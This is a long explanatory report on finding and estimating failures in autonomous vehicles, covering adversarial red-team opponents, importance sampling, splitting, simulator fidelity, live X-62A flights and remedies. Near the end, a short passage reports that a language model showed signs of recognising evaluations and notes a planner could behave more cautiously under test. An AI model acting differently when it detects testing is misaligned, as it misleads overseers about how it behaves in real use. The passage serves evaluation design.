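If a red team attacks a system for a month and fails, that proves little about how exploitable the system is. In game theory, a player's *exploitability* is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against perfect play. In an evenly balanced game, perfect play wins half the time, so the adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games showed that its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. An adversary that wins 10% of games shows nothing about exploitability, because a better one may exist. Results from a trained opponent can therefore establish only a minimum for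 the weakness.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained specifically to beat it won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions were probably harder to exploit, but the study treats its figures as lower bounds, since a better opponent might have won more.

This happened in the Go experiments. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of KataGo held up quite well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those versions were no more robust than the others, and that their earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

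A failed attack is still some evidence of a system's robustness if the testers report how much effort they put into it. "We found no weakness" means little on its own. If the testers add that they trained ten different opponents, each with a tenth of the computing used to train the system, a decision-maker can compare that effort with what an enemy could manage. By comparison, beating KataGo took much less computing than training it did.

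More testing can't make up for a wrong assumption about how the enemy will behave. Testers who assume an agile, aggressive opponent might never send a drone that hovers. The best protection is to test against a variety of opponents, including ones whose tactics seem too poor to be worth trying.

A frozen copy of the system can also go out of date. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices for AI agents that help to run operations. They point out that an agent that keeps memories between sessions is no longer the system that was tested a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it. An opponent trained against last week's copy may miss a weakness the agent has developed since. Most vehicles in this field don't yet accumulate memories, but any that do will need repeated test attacks while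 in service.

Finally, few people are available to do the work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, heavily planned and dependent on skilled professionals. In Europe, Sofia and colleagues still list adversarial testing of defence software as something to establish in 2026 and 2027. Learned opponents can take over much of the repetitive work, but Ward and colleagues say their intruder is no substitute for a real red team, which would spend a long time planning and would target the people and computers as well as the robots.

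## How likely is a failure that a search has found?

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used two methods to search for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the scenario, a car cut in front of the truck while the search algorithm added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a diffusion model caused collisions in about 3% of 300 runs. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs. All three methods used the same truck software and the same model of sensor errors.

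Neither search result shows how often the truck would crash. The percentages differ because one algorithm steered the simulation toward crashes more strongly than the other. The random runs are better evidence of frequency. None of the 2,000 ended in a crash, so the crash rate in that scenario is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 1 in 670, though it could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

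That difference matters when deciding whether to field a system. For a fleet that flies 100,000 sorties, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 losses, and a rate of 1 in a billion almost certainly means none. Haugh and colleagues wanted tests that look for bad outcomes to assess how likely and how serious those outcomes are. Armed forces need both estimates to assign a failure to a risk class. Published tests often don't establish the probability. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that some studies report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

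Adaptive stress testing measures the likelihood of only one sequence of disturbances at a time. In the example of the drone in a corridor, the most likely failure was ten gusts of 1.2 metres. The chance that all ten gusts fall within 10 centimetres of that value is about 8 in 10¹⁵. The total chance of failure, which is what testers need, is about 7.4 in 100,000. It is about ten billion times higher because a huge number of other sequences also push the drone too far.

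### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* gets a fair estimate from a deliberately unfair set of runs. Testers draw the disturbances from a distribution tilted towards failure. They then weight each failure by its probability under the true distribution divided by its probability under the tilted one. If the tilt makes a sequence of gusts 1,000 times too common, a failure caused by that sequence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure probability is

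(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail

where N is the number of runs, including those that succeed, p(x) is the true probability density of the disturbances x, and q(x) is their density under the tilted distribution.

The probability that the gusts push the drone more than 12 metres to the right is 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. Random simulation needs about 1.35 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%. If the testers shift the mean of every gust from zero to 1.2 metres, the drone ends up 12 metres to the right on average, so half the runs fail.

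If the gusts in a run add up to S metres, its weight is exp(7.2 − 1.2S). A run that ends 12 metres to the right counts as 0.00075 of a failure, and one that ends at 15 metres counts as 0.00002. The sum of these weights divided by the number of runs still averages 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, but about 430 runs are now enough for a 10% error.

| Mean of each gust (metres) | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for 10% error |
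|---|---|---|
| 0 (random simulation) | 0.0074% | 1.35 million |
| 0.6 | 3% | 4,100 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 430 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 9,700 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 3.3 billion |

The last row shows why a search that makes nearly every run fail can be useless for estimating probability. With a mean of 3 metres, the drone typically ends up 30 metres off course. But in about three-quarters of the failures that would really happen, it ends up 12 to 13 metres off course, and the tilted runs almost never end in that range. An estimate from a few hundred of these runs would usually be more than 10,000 times too low.

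The best tilt would produce only failures, in the same proportions as real failures. However, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that testers can't construct it, because they would need to know the failure probability they are trying to estimate. Algorithms instead learn an approximation, but they need many examples of failures to do so. An earlier search can help by finding the drone's most likely failure, which is a very good place to centre the tilt.

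### When the search has missed a way to fail

Suppose the corridor also has a wall 11 metres to the left, but the search found only failures on the right. The drone hits the left wall with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so its total failure probability is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 3,100. Testers who shift every gust to the right will still estimate about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the true value. The error they calculate from their own runs will still be about 10%, so they will see no sign of the missed failures.

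In theory, the method is still unbiased, meaning that its answer is right on average, because the tilted distribution can produce every failure that the true one can, including those caused by gusts to the left. But that average depends on runs that reach the left wall, each of which would count as more than 700 million failures. Only about one tilted run in 6 trillion would get there, so in practice nobody will ever see one.

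In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that testers can underestimate the probability of failure even when the apparent error of their estimate is reasonable. Their proof covers a simple case with one normally distributed disturbance and two regions of failure. If testers sample around only one region, their estimate settles on the probability of that region alone. The researchers warn that other black-box methods, including the cross-entropy method, carry the same risk.

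The remedy is easy once testers know about both regions. If half the runs shift the gusts 1.2 metres to the right and half shift them 1.1 metres to the left, about 540 runs give a 10% error for the total. Finding all the regions is harder, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) says it may take a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many variables. That difficulty is a good reason to reward a search for finding varied failures, even if it then finds fewer failures overall.

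Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit instead. A neural network learns a boundary wide enough to contain every failure, so any mistake makes the estimate too high. The guarantee holds only if increasing the disturbances can never turn a failure into a success. The drone between two walls doesn't meet this condition, because a stronger push to the right can keep it from hitting the left wall.

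Random simulation is an extra check that takes little computation. In 30,000 random runs, the drone would fail about ten times, whereas the faulty estimate predicts about two failures. Most of the failures would be on the left, so the testers would see what they had missed. But this check would almost certainly also miss a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

### Splitting

*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating a series of more likely events that lead to it. Suppose an underwater vehicle collides with an obstacle in one mission out of 10,000. Testers simulate 1,000 missions, and in 100 of them the vehicle comes within 100 metres of the obstacle. They copy each of those 100 missions ten times from that moment and continue the copies with new disturbances. If a tenth of the copies come within 30 metres, the testers copy those ten times each, and they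 repeat the process for the tenth that come within 10 metres. If a tenth of the last 1,000 copies collide, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 4,000 runs, most of them partial, whereas 4,000 random missions would have a two-in-three chance of producing no collision.

Splitting doesn't require a tilted distribution, but it does need a measure of progress towards failure and a simulator that can restart from a saved moment. If the navigation software sometimes crashes in open water, the distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't predict those crashes, and a search that uses it to measure progress will concentrate on the wrong missions. The copies are also related to each other, so if all 100 of the first near misses happened on the obstacle's left side, the later stages may never explore the right.

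### What driving studies have achieved

In the drone example, importance sampling looks about 3,000 times as fast as random simulation, but realistic problems are harder. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a self-driving car among five others on a Californian motorway. They used the cross-entropy method to learn a tilted distribution over about 500 variables, including the other drivers' habits. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

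That comparison leaves out the runs needed to learn the distribution. For one version of the car, learning took 500,000 runs and the estimate another 100,000. For an event that occurred about once in 80,000 runs, using all 600,000 for random simulation would have given a standard error about half as large as importance sampling did. In a second test, with a camera-based car, learning took only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling did better than random simulation for the rarest event even when those runs were counted.

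A much larger gain came in 2023. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one experiment was more than 99% of them. Apart from these dangerous moves, the other cars drove as people do in recorded traffic.

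In tests on 400 metres of a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of tilted runs. In natural traffic it crashed about once in 6.3 million runs, so the raw percentage overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from the tilted runs agreed with the one from random simulation. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 tilted runs, compared with 190 million random ones.

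This evidence is unusually strong because Feng and colleagues ran 234 million natural tests to check the answer. They also describe a version of their training method that caused more and more crashes as it learned, which would have looked like an improvement judged by the number of crashes alone, but it then underestimated the crash rate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, report the most complete later result in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The tests also exposed a fault that left the car stuck at a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, and Autoware's developers fixed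 it.

To make the rate meaningful, Liu and colleagues first checked their simulated human drivers against five years of Michigan records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is good evidence that the traffic was realistic overall, but it doesn't show how people behave around a self-driving car. The researchers also gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. A rate of one crash every 330 miles is also fairly easy to measure, so the 2023 study is better evidence that the method works for very rare crashes.

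The two studies also suggest how much an absolute rate can depend on the set-up. In 2023 the researchers drove a real car running Autoware among simulated vehicles at the same Michigan test site. They calculated how many natural tests they would otherwise have needed, and that number implies about one crash in 700,000 tests. The software versions, routes and simulated traffic were different, and the published figures don't show which of these accounts for most of the difference between the two rates.

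### When an enemy chooses the disturbances

All these methods need a true distribution to weight the runs by. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how other drivers behave. Road researchers can estimate this from traffic recordings and crash records, but an enemy's actions have no stable distribution to estimate.

Testers can instead look for the worst thing an enemy could feasibly do. Suppose an enemy can interfere with the drone's navigation and add a small push at each of the ten steps. The gusts are still random and have a known distribution, so the testers can calculate the failure probability for any push. The enemy's best choice is to push the drone to the right as hard as possible at every step. If the enemy can push it at most 0.25 metres per step, the chance of failure rises from 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 750. With a limit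 of 0.5 metres the chance is 1 in 74, and with a limit of 1 metre it is about 1 in 4.

Worst-case analysis doesn't require guessing the enemy's intentions, but somebody has to set a limit on what the enemy can do, and the result is extremely sensitive to that limit. A worst case can also be too pessimistic to help with a decision. Almost any aircraft will be lost if the enemy concentrates everything on it, including the crewed aircraft that an autonomous one might replace.

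Another approach is to report a separate failure probability for each enemy tactic. Suppose tests of an uncrewed aircraft give the results in the middle column below, and intelligence staff supply the ranges in the right column.

| Enemy tactic | Chance of failure if the enemy uses it | Share of sorties on which the enemy is expected to use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | The rest |
| Jamming | 1 in 500 | 20% to 60% |
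| Decoys | 1 in 20 | 1% to 10% |

The middle column stays valid when the intelligence changes, as long as the aircraft and the tactics stay the same. A commander who expects no decoys can ignore the last row. Testers can use importance sampling within each row, because wind and sensor noise still have measurable distributions. But "decoys" covers many possible patterns, and an average over them would understate the danger from an enemy who has found the best one. The figure for each tactic should therefore come from the most damaging pattern the testers can find. The list of tactics will also leave out any that nobody has thought of.

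Combining the two columns gives an overall failure rate between about 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 160. Decision-makers can compare this range with the rate they are willing to accept, which they can't easily do with a list of tactics. But the range is only as accurate as the experts' guesses. The most important guess is how often the enemy will use decoys, and it is also the least stable.

Analysts can instead calculate how often an enemy would have to use decoys to make the risk unacceptable. If the air force will accept one failure in 200 sorties and expects jamming on 60% of them, the threshold is about 8% of sorties. Intelligence staff may find it easier to judge whether an enemy could use decoys that often than to estimate the most likely rate.

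The probabilities for each tactic are the most useful of these results, because the testers can measure them and other people can revise the rest. The worst case deserves more weight for a failure such as firing on friendly forces, because an enemy may be able to cause the failure at will even if its average probability is low. Expert ranges are best kept separate from the test results, so that readers can see which numbers came from simulation and which from judgement.

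### Is the failure condition plausible?

Before estimating how likely a condition is, testers have to check that it can happen. Haugh and colleagues imagined a weakness that appears in heavy rain below −40 °C. Those conditions can't occur together, but a simulator can produce them if it draws each weather factor separately. If heavy rain occurs 2% of the time and temperatures below −40 °C occur 1% of the time, the simulator will combine them about once in 5,000 runs. Importance sampling won't correct this, because the distribution assumed to be true is wrong. Over 100,000 sorties, the estimate would include about 20 failures that can't happen.

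Treating disturbances as independent can also lead testers to underestimate the chance of a failure. The drone's gusts were independent, which made a long series of pushes in the same direction very unlikely, but real gusts tend to resemble the ones just before them. If every pair of gusts had a correlation of just 0.1, the chance of failure would rise from 1 in 13,500 to about 1 in 340. Sensor errors can be correlated too, as when a misaligned camera makes the same error in every frame. A tester who rejects a failure as too improbable should therefore check whether it is improbable in reality or only under the simulator's assumptions.

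Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, instead of measuring the truck's real errors. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, but any probability calculated from the model would apply to a truck whose sensors only just met the specification. The modeled errors also average zero, so a sensor with a constant bias could behave worse than the modeled one.

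An enemy makes it harder to judge how plausible a failure is. In the collision-avoidance example from Haugh and colleagues, the false signs of a nearby aircraft would have a probability close to zero in any model of normal air traffic, but a clever enemy could produce them repeatedly.

A failure found in rain at −40 °C may still matter, because the software responds to its sensor readings. If the software fails whenever one sensor reports heavy rain and another reports −40 °C, a broken thermometer could cause the failure on a wet day. An enemy who can't change the weather could also cause it by tampering with the data. If the failure instead requires actual ice to form on the wings in rain at that temperature, the testers can dismiss it.

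A weather expert can rule out some failures, but assessing others takes someone who knows how the sensors work and what an enemy can do to them. Testers should also record why they dismiss each failure, because the reason may later stop being valid. For example, they might dismiss a failure because it requires two independent radars to show the same false target. If an enemy then fields a jammer that can cause this, whoever learns about the jammer will need to find the failures that were dismissed for that reason.

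## Do failures found in simulation happen in the real world?

A simulated failure may never happen in the real world, even if it depends only on ordinary conditions, because the simulator can be wrong about how the vehicle responds to them. For example, if a simulated underwater vehicle turns more slowly than the real one, it will hit obstacles that the real vehicle would avoid. Each of these collisions is a *false alarm*. A simulator can also produce a *missed failure*, which happens in the real world but not in simulation. If the simulated sonar never returns an echo from the seabed, no simulated vehicle will mistake that echo for an obstacle and swerve, even if real vehicles often do.

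### Why search produces false alarms

A search algorithm gets the same score for exposing a flaw in the simulator as for exposing one in the vehicle, so it tends to find both. Suppose the vehicle's true closest approach to an obstacle is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The search selects the runs with the shortest simulated distances, and in most of those the error made the distance too short. When the simulated vehicle just touches the obstacle, the real one would pass 10 metres away on average.

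In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how many failures depended on the choice of simulator. They searched for roads on which lane-keeping software would let a vehicle leave its lane, then repeated the failures in three simulators. When the search used one simulator, only 47% of its failures occurred in all three. When it ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads where the two agreed, the share rose to 70%. Agreement between simulators is a useful filter, although all three could share the same mistake.

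Failures that a simulation misses are more dangerous than false alarms. A false alarm wastes time and may lead to an unnecessary change to working software, but engineers have a good chance of noticing it when they try to reproduce the failure outside the simulator. A missed failure is harder to notice because engineers have little reason to reproduce a run that passed. More computing doesn't help, because a search can't find a failure that the simulator can't produce.

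A simulator can also be right most of the time and still predict failures poorly. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 traffic scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slower, more detailed one. For the two driving programs they tested, the simulators agreed on 62.3% and 78.5% of scenarios, nearly always because the car passed in both. Only 6.5% and 9.3% of the failures in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one, and the simple simulator reproduced only 11.3% and 25.4% of the detailed one's failures. Since most runs pass, a high overall rate of agreement is weak evidence that a simulator predicts failures well.

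### Replaying simulated failures

The best-known physical test of whether simulated failures happen in the real world is a car experiment. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track. In the simulation, a car running the Apollo self-driving software turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

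They then tested seven of these scenarios on the track, with a real car and a dummy on a pulley. In eight runs of two scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, the car was unsafe five times and hit the dummy once. In 15 runs of five scenarios that were safe in simulation, it was safe 14 times. Even if those 15 runs were independent, one unsafe run among them is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs as high as 28%.

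The exception was a scenario in which the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one run on the track. Judged by its simulated distance alone, it looked as safe as the two scenarios that Fremont and colleagues had classed as robustly safe, but they had classed it as marginal because similar scenarios failed. Testers who can repeat only a few simulated passes in live runs should therefore choose them by looking at how neighbouring scenarios ended, which RAPT's boundary pairs already show.

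More recent experiments have used robots and drones. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested a small ground robot that follows a taped track by camera. The researchers used a search to place patches of noise in the camera images and make the robot leave the track. They chose 60 sets of patches, ran each twice in simulation and once on the real robot, and compared each simulated result with the real result for the same patches. The real robot failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated robot failed, and in 28 of the 59 where the simulated robot passed.

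The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the real robot failed with 43 of the 60 sets, so predicting failure every time would have been right 72% of the time. The difference between the tracks explains at least part of the second figure. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different tracks to see whether the patches would work on both. The experiment therefore can't separate simulator errors from the effect of a harder course.

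Faults in a vehicle's decision logic may transfer better, because the same code runs in the simulator and on the vehicle. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested software for search-and-rescue drones by sending it commands at awkward moments. One fault made the drone ignore a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. This happened in every simulated run if the command came within a second, in 65% of runs if it came after one to five seconds, and never after that. The cause was a mode that the flight controller passed through early in the take-off.

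The simulations exposed seven faults of this kind. The drone's own developers had found only one of them in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. Chambers and colleagues judged six safe and practical enough to test in flight, and four occurred. One made the drone switch rapidly between flying its mission and landing, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two faults that did not occur in flight both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. In simulation, the drone ignored the pilot's commands after crossing it, but the real drone obeyed at once.

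*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a further test with a real car on a closed road. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 11 of 15 runs. It failed to avoid an accelerating scooter in 9 of 15, even though the testers had limited the car's speed.

| Experiment | Vehicle | Simulated failures that also occurred in reality | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
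|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Car on a test track | 5 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
| Sohail and colleagues | Small ground robot | 58 of 61 comparisons | 28 of 59 comparisons |
| Chambers and colleagues | Small drone | 4 of 6 faults | Not tested |
| *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* | Car on a closed road | 20 of 30 runs | Not tested |

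Between 60% and 95% of the simulated failures in these experiments also occurred in the real world, which is high enough to make searching in simulation a sensible way to choose live tests. The Keyport trials support the same conclusion, although the team had to adjust some of the conditions. None of the vehicles was a weapon or faced an enemy, so the rates may not apply to a vehicle in combat.

The empty cells in the last column matter more. Replaying only the simulated failures can't reveal failures the simulator missed, and finding those by replaying passes is slow. If one in 1,000 simulated passes would fail at sea, testers would need about 3,000 sea runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. On the Californian track, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take about two months with no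 days off, not counting further setup.

### Accrediting a simulator for a stated use

The US Department of Defense approves a simulator for a particular purpose, not in general. *Verification* checks that the program correctly implements its designers' model. *Validation* checks that the model matches the real world closely enough for the purpose, and *accreditation* is the official decision to accept the model for that purpose. The department's manual *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) sets out procedures for all three when operational or live fire tests depend on a simulation.

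DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, requires each service's operational testers to make their own assessment rather than rely on the developer's approval. The office must also agree to the accreditation plan before anyone carries it out. Its guidance puts more weight on validating the whole simulated system than on validating each part. This is sound advice because accurate sonar and hull models can still give wrong results if the simulator passes data between them too quickly.

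How accurate a simulator has to be depends heavily on its stated use. A simulator used to pick candidates for live tests only has to produce failures that are often real. One used to estimate a failure rate also has to produce them in the right proportions, and one used to support a claim of safety must not miss any important kind of failure. A model that matches a vehicle's average speed and fuel consumption could be good enough for planning routes but wrong about a hard turn in a cross-current. A search for failures is likely to end up in conditions like these, where engineers have the fewest measurements.

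*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) is a good example of a study that claims only a modest use for its simulation results. It tests ways to detect hostile uncrewed boats disguised as ordinary vessels, by checking whether their speed and approach fit their appearance. The simulated encounters begin with recorded positions from real ships, but the attacks are synthetic. The study therefore uses its results only to compare the checks and choose conditions for more realistic tests. It gives no probability of detecting a real attack and does not approve the checks for use.

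### Mixing live and simulated parts

Testers can replace part of a simulation with real equipment. In a *live, virtual and constructive* test, real vehicles operate alongside simulated ones, some of which are controlled by people and others by software. For example, a real uncrewed boat might steer around ten simulated attackers on an empty stretch of sea. Using the real hull, engine and radio removes several sources of simulator error, and a collision with a simulated boat harms nobody.

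Mixed tests can also show which part of a simulation is inaccurate. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a small autonomous boat that collects floating waste. In one set of trials on the water, the boat steered towards simulated bottles, so any difference from the simulation came from the boat's movement or its estimate of its position. In another set, it had to detect real bottles with its camera. If a boat behaves as predicted in the first set but not in the second, engineers know to look at its perception.

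In a laboratory, engineers can connect a vehicle's real computers and control surfaces to simulated water and sensors. *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) found that software behaved comparably in such tests and on real missions, provided the engineers had matched the simulated motion and sensors to the vehicle. These tests can help find a computer that is too slow or a fin that sticks, but the comparison covered missions chosen in advance, not rare failures.

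Real hardware also limits the number of runs, because a live boat needs an hour to complete an hour-long mission. Some software has the same limit. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that decision-making software may work properly only at normal speed, so a faster simulation may be less realistic. Speeding up the simulation to search more scenarios could cause timing faults that wouldn't occur at normal speed, or hide ones that would.

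### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to fly under the control of experimental software. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it can imitate the handling of other aircraft, including the MQ-20 drone. This makes it a *surrogate platform*, a well-understood vehicle that stands in for one that is not ready or is too valuable to risk. The guidebook suggests testing first in simulated physics, then on a small drone, then on a surrogate such as the X-62A, and finally on the intended aircraft. It also cautions that results from a surrogate may not hold for the final vehicle. Software that flies well on the X-62A could fail on a drone with different sensors.

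The aircraft always carries a safety pilot, who can switch the software off. The test teams went from installing the first AI agents to flying dogfights against crewed F-16s in less than a year. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot could hardly correct a bad turn in that time, so it made sense to start with easier manoeuvres.

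Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and they could swap one company's or programme's algorithms for another's in minutes. FlightGlobal reports that the safety pilots never had to intervene during the dogfights. This is encouraging for learned software in a dangerous setting, but because the software kept changing, the flights don't count as 21 trials of one system. Even 21 clean flights with unchanged software would rule out only failure rates above about 13%.

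Later flights have relied less on simulation. When Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in 2024, the software responded to a simulated threat. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes a more recent series of flights in which the software intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times, using live data from an infrared sensor. Such flights can expose errors from sun glare or a faint target that would not appear in a simulator that supplies the target's exact position.

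Some parts of a flight test have to stay simulated. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports trials of software for dodging missiles, again with test pilots on board to disengage it. Testers cannot fire a live missile at a crewed aircraft. The flights can show how the aircraft turns under the software's control, but any conclusion about whether the turn would defeat a real missile still depends on the missile model.

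### Feeding results back into the model

Range results are most valuable when engineers use them to correct the simulator as well as the vehicle. From the false alarms with the drone's geofence, engineers learned which part of their simulator not to trust. After the Californian trials, Fremont and colleagues replayed the pedestrian's actual movements in the simulator, running each test five more times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the model handled a slight uphill slope badly. Where the real and simulated paths differed most, they were 5 to 11 units apart on a scale that counts one metre the same as one second. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

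Repeating the same simulation also gave different results, although the simulator was deterministic. The variation came from the self-driving software or its connection to the simulator. A failure that appears in one run out of five may be hard to reproduce outdoors, so replaying a failure several times in simulation is a simple check before booking a test range.

Engineers can also model where a simulator is likely to be wrong. *SimFusion* trains a classifier on scenarios run in both a simple and a detailed simulator to predict where the two will agree. A search then uses the simple simulator where the classifier predicts agreement and the detailed one elsewhere. It found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator for the same amount of time. But when the researchers rechecked a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, between 16%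 and 20% failed in the detailed one. A navy could try the same approach with sea trials in place of the detailed simulator, but few ranges could run hundreds of scenarios at sea to train the classifier.

Engineers need to test a corrected model against data they didn't use to correct it. If they adjust the drag on a simulated hull until the simulation matches five sea runs, they can't use those same runs to check whether the model is right. They need to keep other runs aside for that, preferably from different conditions.

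### Planners that recognise a test

Vehicles that use a large language model for planning raise a further problem, because the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 Astra model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. This evidence concerns a general-purpose model rather than a military vehicle, but a planner that becomes more cautious when it recognises a simulation would look safer in tests than in use. Simulators provide plenty of clues, such as noise-free position data. Testers can remove the obvious ones and compare the planner's decisions in simulation with those it makes on recorded data from real missions. The concern is much weaker for software that only steers or identifies objects, and nearly all the systems in the published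 searches are of this kind.

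## What can be done about a failure once it is found?

Suppose a search finds that the underwater vehicle hits an obstacle when the cross-current is strong, and the real vehicle then does the same on a test range. Engineers can change its software, keep it out of strong currents or add a monitor that stops it in time. Operators can plan different routes. The programme can also accept the risk and leave the vehicle as it is.

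The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, ranks remedies from most to least effective. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by design changes that make an accident rarer or less harmful, then engineered safety devices, then warnings, and last procedures, training and protective equipment. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because a design change doesn't depend on somebody following a procedure. There is little published data on how well any of these remedies has worked on a military autonomous system, so the case for each rests mostly on argument and a few examples.

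### Finding the cause

The vehicle's software may have failed to perceive the obstacle, misjudged how far the current would push the vehicle, or chosen the riskier route despite getting both right. Haugh and colleagues add that engineers have to distinguish coding errors from unsuitable algorithms and bad training data. They expect this to be slow, if it is possible at all, without a record of the software's internal states.

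Engineers can check a suspected cause by replaying the failure with one part replaced. If they give the route planner the obstacle's true position and the collision disappears, the fault was probably in perception. If the vehicle still hits the obstacle, they can correct its estimate of the current and try again.

Bad training data can be hard to spot. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis software that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. The software would pass any test whose pictures had the same bias. The remedy is to train it on better pictures, but reading the code would not have revealed this.

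The cause of a failure can also lie in a procedure. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes in more detail the hazard analysis that found 50 extra safety issues in an aircraft under neural-network control. The team did the analysis after the aircraft had gone through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They found that some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and that the aircraft's protection against leaving its flight limits was inadequate. The findings led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. This is good evidence that the analysis caught problems the earlier reviews had missed, but it doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented.

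### Repair and retraining

Engineers can fix an ordinary bug with little loss of capability. If the software divides by zero when a sensor fails, they can correct the line and rerun the same inputs.

Retraining is less predictable. Engineers add examples of the failure to the training data and train the network again, but all of its behaviour depends on the same adjustable numbers, so correcting one response can change others. The drone in the corridor, for example, fails on about 7.4 flights in 100,000. Suppose retraining removes that failure, but the new network fails a tenth of the time in low sun, which the drone meets on one flight in 1,000. The new failure occurs on 10 flights in 100,000, so the drone is less safe even though it passes every test it used to fail. Engineers would need about 40,000 random runs without a failure to rule out, with 95% confidence, a new failure as common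 as the old one.

Even a perfect repair removes only the risk from the failures it fixes. Testers can roughly estimate how many faults remain by comparing two independent searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose one search finds 20 distinct faults and another finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second search found half of the first one's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total and five are still unknown. If the two searches had only two faults in common, the estimate would be 150, with 117 unknown. The true number is probably higher, because searches tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

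### When developers tune to the tests

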